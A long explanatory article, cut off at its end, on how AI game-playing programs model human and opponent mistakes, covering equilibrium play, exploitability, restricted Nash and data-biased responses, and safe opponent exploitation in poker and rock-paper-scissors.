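# When an AI System Should Assume That the Human It Deals With May Make Mistakes

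## Equilibrium play and exploitative play

An AI system that deals with people has to assume something about how well they choose. It can assume they will always find the best move, or it can guess which mistakes they are likely to make and act on that guess. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, describes this choice most exactly, and computer scientists have worked it out in most detail for poker.

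Poker is convenient for studying this question because players hide their cards, even good players make mistakes, and each mistake can be measured in chips. A program can play a strategy so well balanced that no opponent, however skilled, can expect to profit against it. Alternatively, it can use an opponent model, an estimate of how the other player chooses among actions, and depart from the balanced strategy to exploit the mistakes the model predicts. Departing from the balanced strategy usually wins more against weak players, but it also creates weaknesses that a strong player, or a weak one who notices them, can exploit.

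### Value, best response and exploitability

The theory is cleanest for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two-player poker is one, as long as nobody takes a fee from the pot. A strategy in such a game is a complete rule for play that covers every situation the player could meet, and it may involve chance: "with this hand, bluff one time in five" is a perfectly good part of a strategy. Write u(s, t) for the first player's average payoff when she plays strategy s and her opponent plays t. The opponent's average payoff is then −u(s, t). The value of the game, v, is the average payoff the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

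v = max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ]

The formula reads from the inside out. For each s, the opponent picks the reply t that is worst for the first player, and the first player then picks the s whose worst case is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the result is the same if the opponent has to commit first. A player with the right strategy therefore loses nothing by announcing it in advance, as long as they keep their cards hidden.

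An equilibrium strategy is one that reaches this maximum. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat.

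Three more quantities complete the vocabulary:

- The best response to t is the strategy s that makes u(s, t) as large as possible.
- The exploitability of s is v − min over t of u(s, t), or how far below the value of the game s can fall against the opponent best suited to beat it.
- The exploitation that s achieves against t is u(s, t) − v, the gain above the value of the game that comes from the opponent's mistakes.

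Exploitability is never negative, and only equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines it the same way and calls the largest possible exploitation of a given opponent the best-response gain. A player who sticks to equilibrium against a flawed opponent forgoes up to that amount.

### A biased opponent at rock-paper-scissors

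Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Against an opponent who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. The equilibrium strategy uses all three equally often, so it averages 0.

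The best response is therefore to throw paper every time, which gains an average of 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so the exploitability of "always paper" is 1. A compromise is to throw paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, which reduces the exploitability to 1/3 and keeps two-thirds of the gain if the opponent doesn't adapt.

| Strategy | Average gain per round against the biased opponent | Exploitability |
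|---|---|---|
| Each throw one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper every time | 0.25 | 1 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The gamble is worth taking only if the player is sure enough of the opponent model. Let q be the probability that the opponent is still playing 50/25/25, and assume that otherwise the opponent plays whatever is worst for the player. Always throwing paper earns 0.25q − (1 − q) on average, which beats uniform play only if q exceeds 80%. For the mixture of paper and rock, the threshold drops to about 67%. Restricted Nash response, a method from poker research, searches for such compromises in much larger games.

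Rock-paper-scissors is a misleading example in one respect. Uniform play earns exactly 0 against every opponent, however bad, so a player who wants to win anything has to take a risk. In poker, some actions lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. For example, the two of spades with the seven of hearts is about the worst starting hand in two-player Texas hold'em, and playing it loses more on average than folding it. An equilibrium player profits from such mistakes, which the literature calls gifts, without looking for them.

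### How people actually play

People deviate from equilibrium, though less crudely than the opponent in the example. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, studied Roshambull, a Facebook application whose users played about 2.6 million rock-paper-scissors matches between May and August 2007. Before each match, the application displayed the opponent's past throws. This record doesn't help against someone who plays the equilibrium strategy, yet 47% of the 7,758 experienced players reacted to it to a statistically significant degree. Typically, they threw more rock against people with a history of throwing scissors. When the share of scissors in an opponent's record was 17.6 percentage points higher, newcomers were 4.2 points more likely to throw rock, and experienced players who had played 100 games were 9.4 points more likely.

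Only 18% of the experienced players chose their throws at overall frequencies that differed significantly from one-third each. Their errors were mostly in how they responded to what they saw, and those responses made them predictable. The researchers calculated that someone who played a best response to the predictable part of this play would win an average of 14.3 cents per one-dollar throw, while the average experienced player won 1.49 cents. Part of the reason for the gap may be that players had to remember their own record to foresee how an opponent would react to it, because the application did not display it.

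A computer can easily remember earlier rounds. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) had volunteers play 300 rounds against a very small learning program that predicted each throw from the previous two rounds. The 298 people the researchers judged to be paying attention averaged 15.4 more losses than wins, a net loss of about 0.05 per round, far less than the 0.25 in the worked example. The standard deviation was 28.1, while chance alone would produce about 14, so some people probably did outguess the program.

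Large language models can now find such patterns without being specially designed to do so. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, set several models against 15 rock-paper-scissors bots with exploitable habits and compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, all since overtaken by newer models, reached a near-optimal win rate against the simpler bots sooner than the people did, though the people eventually reached a similar rate. The researchers also searched for the simplest programs that reproduced each group's play. The program for humans tracked how often the opponent made each throw, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked what the opponent tended to throw after each previous throw. Because the opponents were bots, the experiment measures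 how fast a model can find a regularity but does not directly measure how much it could win from a person.

### Why Libratus and Pluribus mostly ignored their opponents' mistakes

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who made the two best known of the strongest poker programs, mostly did not build them around opponent models. In January 2017 their program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four specialist professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where a big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand. Libratus had computed its basic strategy by playing against itself, as an approximation to equilibrium, and refined it during play with further calculations of the same kind.

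Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), say they left out opponent models because, apart from one conservative family of methods, "trying to exploit the opponent opens up oneself to being exploited". Libratus did collect data on its opponents, but it used the data mainly to improve its own strategy. Each night it computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had favoured and that its strategy handled only roughly, which made the strategy sounder against everyone. As a small exception, some of the overnight calculations assumed that the opponent would keep using a particular bet size, and Libratus used those results only against players who bet that way most of the time. Brown and Sandholm concede that this could be viewed as exploitative.

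Pluribus, the 2019 successor to Libratus, played six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. It never adapted to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm's reasons were the danger of counter-exploitation and a shortage of data, since outside small games the existing methods of exploitation had to observe too many hands to compete with human ability. However, the case for equilibrium play is weaker for Pluribus than for Libratus. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, because players who each compute an equilibrium separately may choose different ones, and their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. The method behind Pluribus is also not certain to find an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm accepted this and set the practical goal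 of consistently beating elite professionals.

The record of these programs indicates that, in a game as intricate as poker, even experts make enough costly mistakes for a program to beat them soundly without modelling them. Modelling might still have increased the programs' winnings, and against weaker players the difference could be large. Human professionals generally do adapt to their opponents. According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, most of them think that staying competitive at the top takes a blend of equilibrium and exploitative play, and the former professional Igor Kurganov advises fewer exploitative adjustments against players who seem at least as good as oneself. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, reports that a popular commercial training tool for Omaha poker now lets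 users hold an opponent's mistakes constant and practise against the resulting strategy.

### Two models of error

Modeling mistakes requires a theory of how people make them. The simpler theory is that a person has a fixed tendency, a stable strategy that happens not to be the best one. The opponent who throws rock half the time is an exaggerated example. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson et al., 2016) found that people overplay rock, and some participants said that rock seemed stronger. Other studies have not consistently found this bias. Under this theory, a past mistake is evidence that the person will make the same mistake again.

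The alternative is noisy rationality. Here people usually choose better options, and err more often when the difference is small. If option a has value Q(a) to the person, then

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / [ sum over all options b of exp(Q(b)/β) ]

so that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/β). The number β measures the amount of error. As β approaches 0 the person always picks the best option, and as it grows without limit the choice becomes uniformly random. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, write the model in this way. Many others put the parameter on top, as exp(β × value), so that a higher β means less error, and a reader who moves between papers has to check which convention is in force. Here a higher β always means more error.

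If β is $10, someone choosing between two phone plans worth $50 and $40 a month to her picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If the worse plan were worth only $10, the probability would fall below 2%. If instead β doubled to $20, it would rise to about 38%.

The two models can lead to opposite choices of strategy. Against a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses uniformly at random, every throw is worth 0, so a noisily rational opponent makes each a third of the time, at any β. If the player always throws paper and the opponent knows it, rock, paper and scissors are worth −1, 0 and 1 to the opponent, who at β = 1 throws them about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. The paper player then loses about 0.58 a round. Against an opponent with a fixed tendency towards rock, the same strategy would have kept winning 0.25 a round.

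*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the related example of a commuter who has three routes to work and takes a slower one four days in a row. If the commuter's goal is known, the noisy-rationality model still predicts the fastest route for day five, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others. Most people would expect the slower route again. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the noisy-rationality formula to whole habits rather than single trips, so each day's choice updates the estimate of which habit the commuter has. In a cooking game, their version predicted human players' behaviour far better than the standard one did.

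The Facebook data suggest that no single model will fit everybody. Batzilis and colleagues compared a version of noisy rationality with a rule that players make the best reply to the opponent's record. The noisy model fitted significantly better for 18.3% of experienced players and the simple rule for 17.5%. For the rest, neither model fitted significantly better than the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the more general objection that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice. Even so, noisy rationality is a standard model for inferring what people want from what they choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes its use in training language models on human comparisons of their answers, where developers usually assume one fixed level of noise.

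### The roles a human can have

In all the games above, the human is an opponent, and in poker it is fair to profit from another player's bad call. Most people who deal with an AI system are not its opponents, so the same model of their errors has different uses. Six roles matter, and one person may hold several at once.

- For an opponent, whose loss is the system's gain, the question is how much the system can win from mistakes without risking a larger loss of its own.
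- For a partner, who shares the system's goal, it is whether the system should plan around the partner's likely mistakes or rely on the partner to play well.
- For a principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts, it is when the system should follow an instruction that may itself be a mistake.
- For a counterparty, the person or agent on the other side of a negotiation, it is whether the system may use the counterparty's errors to get its principal a better deal.
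- For a target of persuasion, it is at what point fitting a message to the way someone thinks becomes manipulation, meaning influence that works through a person's errors or weaknesses and not through reasons the person could endorse.
- For an evaluator, whose judgement of the system's output developers use to train or approve it, it is how to correct for mistaken judgements without training the system to profit from them.

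## Limiting the loss when the opponent model is wrong

A best response earns as much as possible against one particular strategy but doesn't limit losses against others, so its value depends on the opponent model being right. Models are built from a limited number of observations, opponents change, and a model of a person is never exact. Poker researchers at the University of Alberta measured how much a program can lose through such errors and worked out how it can profit from a model while limiting that loss.

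### Why best responses are brittle

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built responses to seven programs that played two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. They modelled each program by recording how often it took each action in each kind of situation, typically over five million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random. The full game has almost 10<sup>18</sup> states, too many for an exact calculation, so they computed the best response in a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. They tested these strategies in the full game against all seven programs and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium program.

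The researchers measured winnings per hand in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. Each response beat the program it was tuned to, with margins including 137 millibets against PsOpti4, 1,048 against A80 and 2,170 against A60. But the responses lost 35 of their 42 pairings with programs they weren't tuned to. The response that won 2,170 from A60 lost 701 to A80, almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. A60 was a failed experiment and a very weak player, but it beat all six responses tuned to other programs.

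CFR5 lost to none of the seven programs and beat all the responses. But it won only 93 millibets a hand from A60, less than a twentieth of what the tuned response won.

Even a small error in the model reduced winnings substantially. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method applied to the same simplified game and differed only in how long the computation ran. Against S1239, the response to S1399 won 75 millibets, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response to S1239 itself.

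### ε-safe strategies

One remedy is to fix the largest acceptable loss before consulting the model. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy s ε-safe if its average payoff never falls more than ε below the value of the game:

u(s, t) ≥ v − ε for every opponent strategy t

A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. An ε-safe best response is the ε-safe strategy with the highest payoff against the opponent model. When ε is 0, only equilibrium strategies qualify. As ε grows, more strategies qualify, until the result is an ordinary best response.

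The guarantee holds however bad the model is. A wrong model can lead the player to choose a poor strategy from the permitted set, but every strategy in that set guarantees the same minimum payoff. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) calls the permitted loss a safety budget and applies it even to the hands a program plays mainly to learn about its opponent.

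In rock-paper-scissors, the ε-safe best response is easy to compute because the guarantee is one linear inequality for each of the opponent's three throws. Johanson and his co-authors considered the direct calculation infeasible for even moderately large games, so they looked for a way to get the same strategies from existing software for computing equilibria.

### The restricted Nash response

Their solution, the restricted Nash response, builds doubt about the model into the rules of the game. It takes three steps:

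1. Take the opponent model m and choose a number p between 0 and 1.
2. Add a chance event before each hand. With probability p, the opponent must follow m for the whole hand. Otherwise, the opponent may play in any way. Only the opponent sees which has happened.
3. Compute an equilibrium of this enlarged game. The player's half of it is the restricted Nash response.

Johanson and colleagues give the example of meeting a new version of a familiar program. If the player expects it to play 75% of hands exactly as the old one did, p is 0.75, and the program could play the other 25% in any way.

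The free opponent is more dangerous than an ordinary equilibrium player. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, point out, this opponent knows that the player is trying to exploit m and chooses the reply that punishes the attempt most. The player's problem is therefore

max over s of [ p × u(s, m) + (1 − p) × min over t of u(s, t) ]

Apart from a constant, this is the same as maximizing

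p × exploitation − (1 − p) × exploitability

Johanson and colleagues proved that for any p above 0, a restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. This is because a strategy that earned more against the model without being more exploitable would have a higher score under the formula, so the solver would have returned it instead.

The same formula limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy has no exploitability and never earns less than the value of the game, so its score is at least 0. The restricted Nash response must score at least as high, so its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its exploitation of the model. With p at 0.5, the player never risks more than it would gain if the model were right. With p at 0.9, the risk can be nine times that gain. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing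 Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, proved a version of this bound for programs that plan only part of the game at a time. In their tests on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, exploitability was usually far below the bound. At p = 0.5, it rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

### The method applied to rock-paper-scissors

For the biased opponent of the earlier example, who throws rock half the time, the restricted Nash response takes only three forms:

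| Probability p that the opponent must follow the model | Response | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each throw one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.167 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Paper every time | 0.25 | 1 |

When p is below 2/3, the free opponent can hide the bias completely. The model's rock throws make up p/2 of all rounds, which is less than one-third, so the free opponent can choose throws that bring the overall frequencies back to one-third each. No strategy earns anything on average against uniform throws, so the player gains nothing by taking a risk.

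When p is above 2/3, the free opponent can no longer offset the model's excess rock. At p = 0.8, its best strategy is to throw scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. Combined with the model, that makes 40% rock, 27% paper and 33% scissors. Rock and paper each earn the player 0.067 against this combination, while scissors loses, so the player drops scissors altogether. The player profits from paper and includes rock because it beats scissors, the natural counter to paper. Playing paper every time would add only 0.083 to the gain but 2/3 to the exploitability, so under the formula it is better only when p exceeds 8/9.

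If the player had instead assumed that an opponent who departs from the model plays the equilibrium strategy, rock would be the most common throw at any p above 0. The best response would then always be pure paper, which has an exploitability of 1. The restricted Nash response avoids this by assuming that an opponent who departs from the model plays a best response to the player's own strategy.

A simpler compromise is to use a biased coin to choose each round between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. To keep exploitability at 1/3, the player would throw paper in a third of rounds and choose uniformly in the rest. That gains only 0.083, half as much as the restricted Nash response at the same exploitability, because the uniform rounds still include scissors, which loses to this opponent's favourite throw and gives no useful protection.

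Some mistakes can be exploited without added risk. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe player who replies badly when the first player opens in a corner. Perfect play leads to a draw from either the corner or the centre, so the restricted response switches to the corner as soon as p is above 0. In another position, a move that would lose to a perfect player confuses this one. The response takes that risk only when p exceeds 0.5.

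### Results against poker programs

Johanson and colleagues repeated their tournament with restricted Nash responses, choosing p separately for each program so that exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand. The table gives the results in the same unit.

| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Best response, worst result against the other six | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, worst result against the other six | CFR5, against that program |
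|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −1 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −89 | 234 | 1 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −22 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −7 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | 9 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −77 | 112 | 6 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | 21 | 17 |

The cap on exploitability removed almost three-quarters of the possible gain against the two weakest programs, though the restricted responses still won six or seven times as much as CFR5. It removed almost none of the gain against the three S programs. The restricted response to S1399 now won 105 millibets from the very similar program S1239, only 6 less than the restricted response to S1239 did. All seven restricted responses lost to CFR5, but by at most 45 millibets, whereas the best responses had lost by up to 620.

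The researchers also varied p from 0 to 1 against PsOpti4 and A80 and plotted the gain against exploitability. Both curves rose steeply and then flattened, so a player could remove most of the exploitability by giving up a small part of the maximum gain. Li and Huang found the same shape in Leduc hold'em. Against an opponent who called too often, a restricted response at p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. But against an opponent who strayed only mildly from equilibrium, a player could gain almost nothing while keeping exploitability low. The full best response to that opponent was the most exploitable strategy they plotted, because a best response goes to extremes even when doing so gains very little.

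Coin-flip mixtures did badly in poker too. Li and Huang gave two programs the same running estimates of the opponent. One played the best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The other used a form of restricted response with p fixed at 0.5. The mixture earned slightly more (0.23 chips a hand versus 0.19) but was far more exploitable (2.04 chips versus 0.14).

In all these tests, the program had a model of its opponent or of a closely related one. Playing an opponent nobody has modelled is a harder test. Johanson and colleagues ran matches of 1,000 hands in which a learning rule chose among four ready-made responses according to how well each was doing. Two of the opponents, Bluffbot and Monash, came from other developers and had not been used to build the responses. The learning rule won more from these two than CFR5 did when the rule chose among restricted responses,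 but it performed poorly when choosing among best responses. Because there were only two such opponents, this is modest evidence that restricted responses exploit weaknesses that many players share.

The method does have to solve the whole enlarged game, which is impractical when the game is very large. Programs for such games search a few moves ahead and usually assume perfect play after that, so they miss mistakes that come later. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý illustrate this with a game of Battleships on a board of four squares, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left square last. A player who hides the ship there wins every time. An earlier method that looked ahead only until the ship was placed didn't find this strategy and earned no more than the value of the game. Their method keeps using the opponent model beyond the point where the search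 stops, and it found the top-left square even on a 25-square board with more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of play.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

The restricted Nash response applies one p to the whole model, even though a real model is more accurate in some situations than in others. A program with data from a million hands has a million examples of the first bet, but it may have only two examples, or none, of a third raise on the last card.

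Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this unevenness could make the method fail. They tested it against Orange, a slightly over-aggressive program from which a perfectly informed player could win at most 28 millibets a game. As they raised p, the restricted Nash responses won more and more from the model of Orange, but began to do markedly worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. Even large amounts of data from Orange playing itself were useless, because Orange never entered many of the situations that a new opponent could force on it. The model had Orange always call in those situations, which was only a guess, and the responses exploited that guess.

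Their remedy, the data biased response, sets the trust in the model separately at each decision point. At a decision point I, the opponent in the modified game follows the model with probability c(I) and plays freely otherwise. Where the program has no observations, c(I) is 0, and the player prepares for the worst. One of the rules they tried is

c(I) = P<sub>max</sub> × n/(n + s)

where n is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at that point, s is a constant and P<sub>max</sub> is a ceiling on trust. With s and P<sub>max</sub> both equal to 1, one observation gives a trust of 50%, three give 75% and nine give 90%. If the opponent has folded all three times in some situation, the calculation assumes a fold at least 75% of the time there and whatever hurts the player most in the rest.

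The researchers compared this curve with three simpler rules. Full trust after a single observation still went wrong, because one or two observations are too few to estimate a frequency reliably. The other two rules, waiting for ten observations and raising trust gradually over the first ten, avoided the problem, as did the curve, even with P<sub>max</sub> at 1. With data from only 100 or 1,000 games, the gradual rule gained very little, but it became only marginally more exploitable as long as P<sub>max</sub> was below 1. It even gained from the games Orange had played against itself, though less.

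The most direct evidence about people comes from a poker website where amateurs played for imaginary money. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that versions of Polaris, the Alberta group's program for playing professionals, won between 120 and 155 millibets a game there. The group then pooled a million of these games, treated all the human players as a single opponent and computed a data biased response to it. This response won 341 ± 59 millibets a game over about 36,000 games, although it used a cruder simplification of poker than the 2008 version of Polaris. Johanson cautions that this was not a controlled experiment, since different people may have played against the different programs. But the gap is large, and it suggests that amateurs share enough mistakes for a program to exploit them without knowing anything about its individual opponent.

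### What the choice of p or ε expresses

An obvious objection is that these methods only replace one difficult decision with another. A player who doesn't know how far to trust the model now has to choose a number, and the mathematics does not determine which one.

Setting p to the probability that the model is right is usually too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that an opponent who departs from the model knows the player's strategy and makes the best possible reply. Few people do that. Someone who doesn't fit the model is more often making different mistakes. A player who is 70% sure of the model and sets p to 0.7 is therefore guarding against a much stronger opponent in the other 30% of cases than they are likely to face.

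It is safer to read p as setting an exchange rate between gain and exploitability. The player accepts one more unit of exploitability only if it brings at least (1 − p)/p units of gain. That is one unit of gain at p = 0.5 and a ninth of a unit at p = 0.9.

Setting the loss limit ε requires no probability. The limit is the average amount the player is prepared to lose per game if the model is useless and the opponent is as dangerous as possible. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the two approaches as equivalent, but a small change in p can change the exploitability a lot. In the rock-paper-scissors example, raising p from 0.88 to 0.90 triples it, from 1/3 to 1. Setting ε to 0.2 gives an intermediate strategy (paper 53%, rock 33% and scissors 13%) that gains 0.1. The restricted Nash response can produce that strategy only when p is exactly 2/3, and there it ties with others. In Li and Huang's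 tests, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the intended loss limit by 65%. They let p rise only as evidence of mistakes accumulates, and they check the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. Johanson and colleagues had also, in effect, chosen ε first when they adjusted p to reach 100 millibets.

Whether 100 millibets per hand is a sensible limit depends on the stakes and the number of hands. Over 1,000 hands, it allows an average loss of 100 bets. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand at about 6,000 millibets, so luck typically moves the result over 1,000 hands by about 190 bets. A player losing 100 millibets per hand could easily mistake the loss for bad luck.

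McCracken and Bowling compare the limit to insurance, since it lowers the player's score a little when the model is good and prevents large losses when it is bad. Because a fixed ε stops the player from fully exploiting a weak opponent and lets a strong one keep winning ε indefinitely, they let ε change with the results so far. They tested this on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an international competition. Fifteen scored significantly higher with the limit, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest one's total rose from −19,674 to 101, while the strongest program's fell only from 4,123 to 4,116.

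## Risking only what the opponent's mistakes have paid

A fixed loss limit stays the same however the match is going. A player who has already profited from an opponent's mistakes could lose some of that profit and still do no worse than an equilibrium player. McCracken and Bowling used this idea in Safe Policy Selection, their rule for changing ε during a match.

### Safe Policy Selection

In each round t, the player chooses the strategy that looks best against the model among those that are safe to within the current limit, ε(t). After seeing the opponent's move a, the player updates the limit:

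ε(t + 1) = ε(t) + u(s, a) − v + f(t + 1)

Here s is the strategy the player has just used, so u(s, a) − v is how much its payoff against a exceeds the value of the game. The limit rises after a good round and falls after a bad one. The last term, f, is an allowance the player receives every round regardless of results. In rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling set f(t) to 1/t, so the limit starts at f(1) = 1.

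The worst possible opponent wins as much as the limit allows in every round. The player loses 1 in the first round and then only the new allowance in each later round, which is 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The losses total about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, which is the sense in which McCracken and Bowling proved the method safe. But the total keeps growing, and the guarantee is weak in a short match. Over ten rounds the player could lose 2.9, or 0.29 a round, which is more than the 0.25 a round that a perfect model of the biased opponent would earn.

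The loss in their 1,000-round matches was close to the theoretical figure. Programs that had been losing to an opponent now lost to it by 3.7 on average. One of them, RussRocker4, had lost by 530 to a strong program called Phasenbott and now lost by 6, while its winning margin over the weakest program, Peterbot, stayed at 992. Programs that had been winning gave up about 4.5 on average. The two large exceptions were both against Peterbot. Knucklehead's margin fell from 803 to 279, and another program's halved. McCracken and Bowling suggest that even a slight change in one program's behaviour can make the other play in a different style.

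They also tried Hedge, a standard learning rule that gradually shifts towards whichever strategy has scored better, with uniform play and the program's own recommendation as the two options. It helped the weaker programs but significantly reduced the scores of five stronger ones, because it could only mix the two strategies, like the coin-flip mixtures described earlier. As *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) explains, a learner of this general type risks losing an amount proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, but can win an amount proportional to the number of rounds if the opponent plays badly. The paper's method combines such learning with equilibrium play and reduces the expected risk to almost nothing.

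### Gifts and the running account

Removing the allowance f would eliminate the loss. The limit would start at zero and grow only through gains from the opponent's mistakes, and whether it ever grew would depend on the game.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out when it can. They had not always thought it possible. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the same two researchers had conjectured in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. They disproved this themselves, first in a 2012 conference paper. An opponent's strategy t is a gift if the player has some equilibrium strategy s* for which

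u(s*, t) > v

The strategy t is not a best response to s*. A player can depart from equilibrium play without expected loss only in games where the opponent can make such mistakes.

Plain rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, because every reply to uniform play scores 0 on average. A cunning opponent could fake a habit of throwing rock without losing points, wait for the player to switch to paper, and then throw scissors. Researchers call this being "taught and exploited". When a mistake is a gift, the opponent has to lose points to teach the false lesson, and the player can limit the later risk to what the opponent has lost.

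Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep track of this payment in a running account, k, which starts at 0. After each round,

new k = old k + u(s, a) − v

The player never uses a strategy whose exploitability exceeds k, so no round can make k negative. In a game without hidden information, the average value of k after T rounds equals the player's expected total winnings minus T × v. The expected total is therefore at least T × v for a match of any length, against any opponent. The player can still lose money through bad luck, as an equilibrium player can.

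### A worked example

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, available only to the opponent, that concedes the round and always loses 1. A sensible opponent never concedes, so the value of the game is still 0, but an opponent who does concede gives the player a gift. Suppose also that the player believes the opponent otherwise throws rock half the time, so that paper is the best response.

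| Round | Account before | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Credit | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Uniform | Concede | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Uniform | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The exploitability of "always paper" is 1, so a one-point concession by the opponent lets the player risk one round of it. In this match the opponent catches on after round 2 and wins back all the player's gains, including the point conceded in round 1. The player then returns to uniform play with a total of 0. This is one point less than uniform play throughout would have earned, but no less than the value of the game, which is all the method guarantees.

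If the opponent had kept throwing rock half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, the account would have grown by an average of 0.25 a round while the player threw paper. Even so, an account of 1 has a 50% chance of eventually running out, because a few early throws of scissors can empty it. The player must then wait for another gift, even though the model was right.

### Why lucky winnings don't count

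The credit u(s, a) is the average payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's move, regardless of which throw the player made. A player who risked actual winnings instead could fall below the value of the game.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly in round 1 wins with probability 1/3. Suppose the player risks that point after a win by throwing paper in round 2, and chooses uniformly again after a tie or a loss. An opponent who expects the paper throws scissors. The player then averages 0 points in round 1 and −1/3 in round 2, because the opponent wins back the player's lucky points but the player doesn't recover the unlucky losses. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule credits uniform play in round 1 with a gain of 0 whether the player wins or loses, so the player has nothing to risk in round 2 and never makes the paper throw that the opponent could exploit.

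### Three ways to spend the account

The three algorithms differ in how soon they use the account:

- RWYWE ("Risk What You've Won in Expectation") plays the best response to the model among all strategies with an exploitability of at most k, so it can use even a small balance.
- BEFEWP ("Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible") waits until k covers the exploitability of the full best response. Until then, it plays whichever equilibrium strategy earns most against the model.
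- BEFFE ("Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation") saves until k covers the full best response in every remaining round, and then exploits to the end.

Suppose the opponent loses only 1/3 by playing the fourth move and makes this mistake every tenth round of a 100-round match. After round 10, RWYWE can play the mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock, whose exploitability is 1/3. BEFEWP can't throw paper until round 31, after the third mistake. BEFFE has accumulated 3 by round 90 and throws paper only in the last three rounds. Waiting this long gives BEFFE more data for the model but leaves few rounds in which to use it.

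RWYWE takes a lot of computation because it must solve for a new safe response every round. Jeary and Turrini suggest that their version of BEFEWP may be more practical, because it falls back on one fixed strategy and otherwise needs only ordinary best-response calculations.

### Hidden cards

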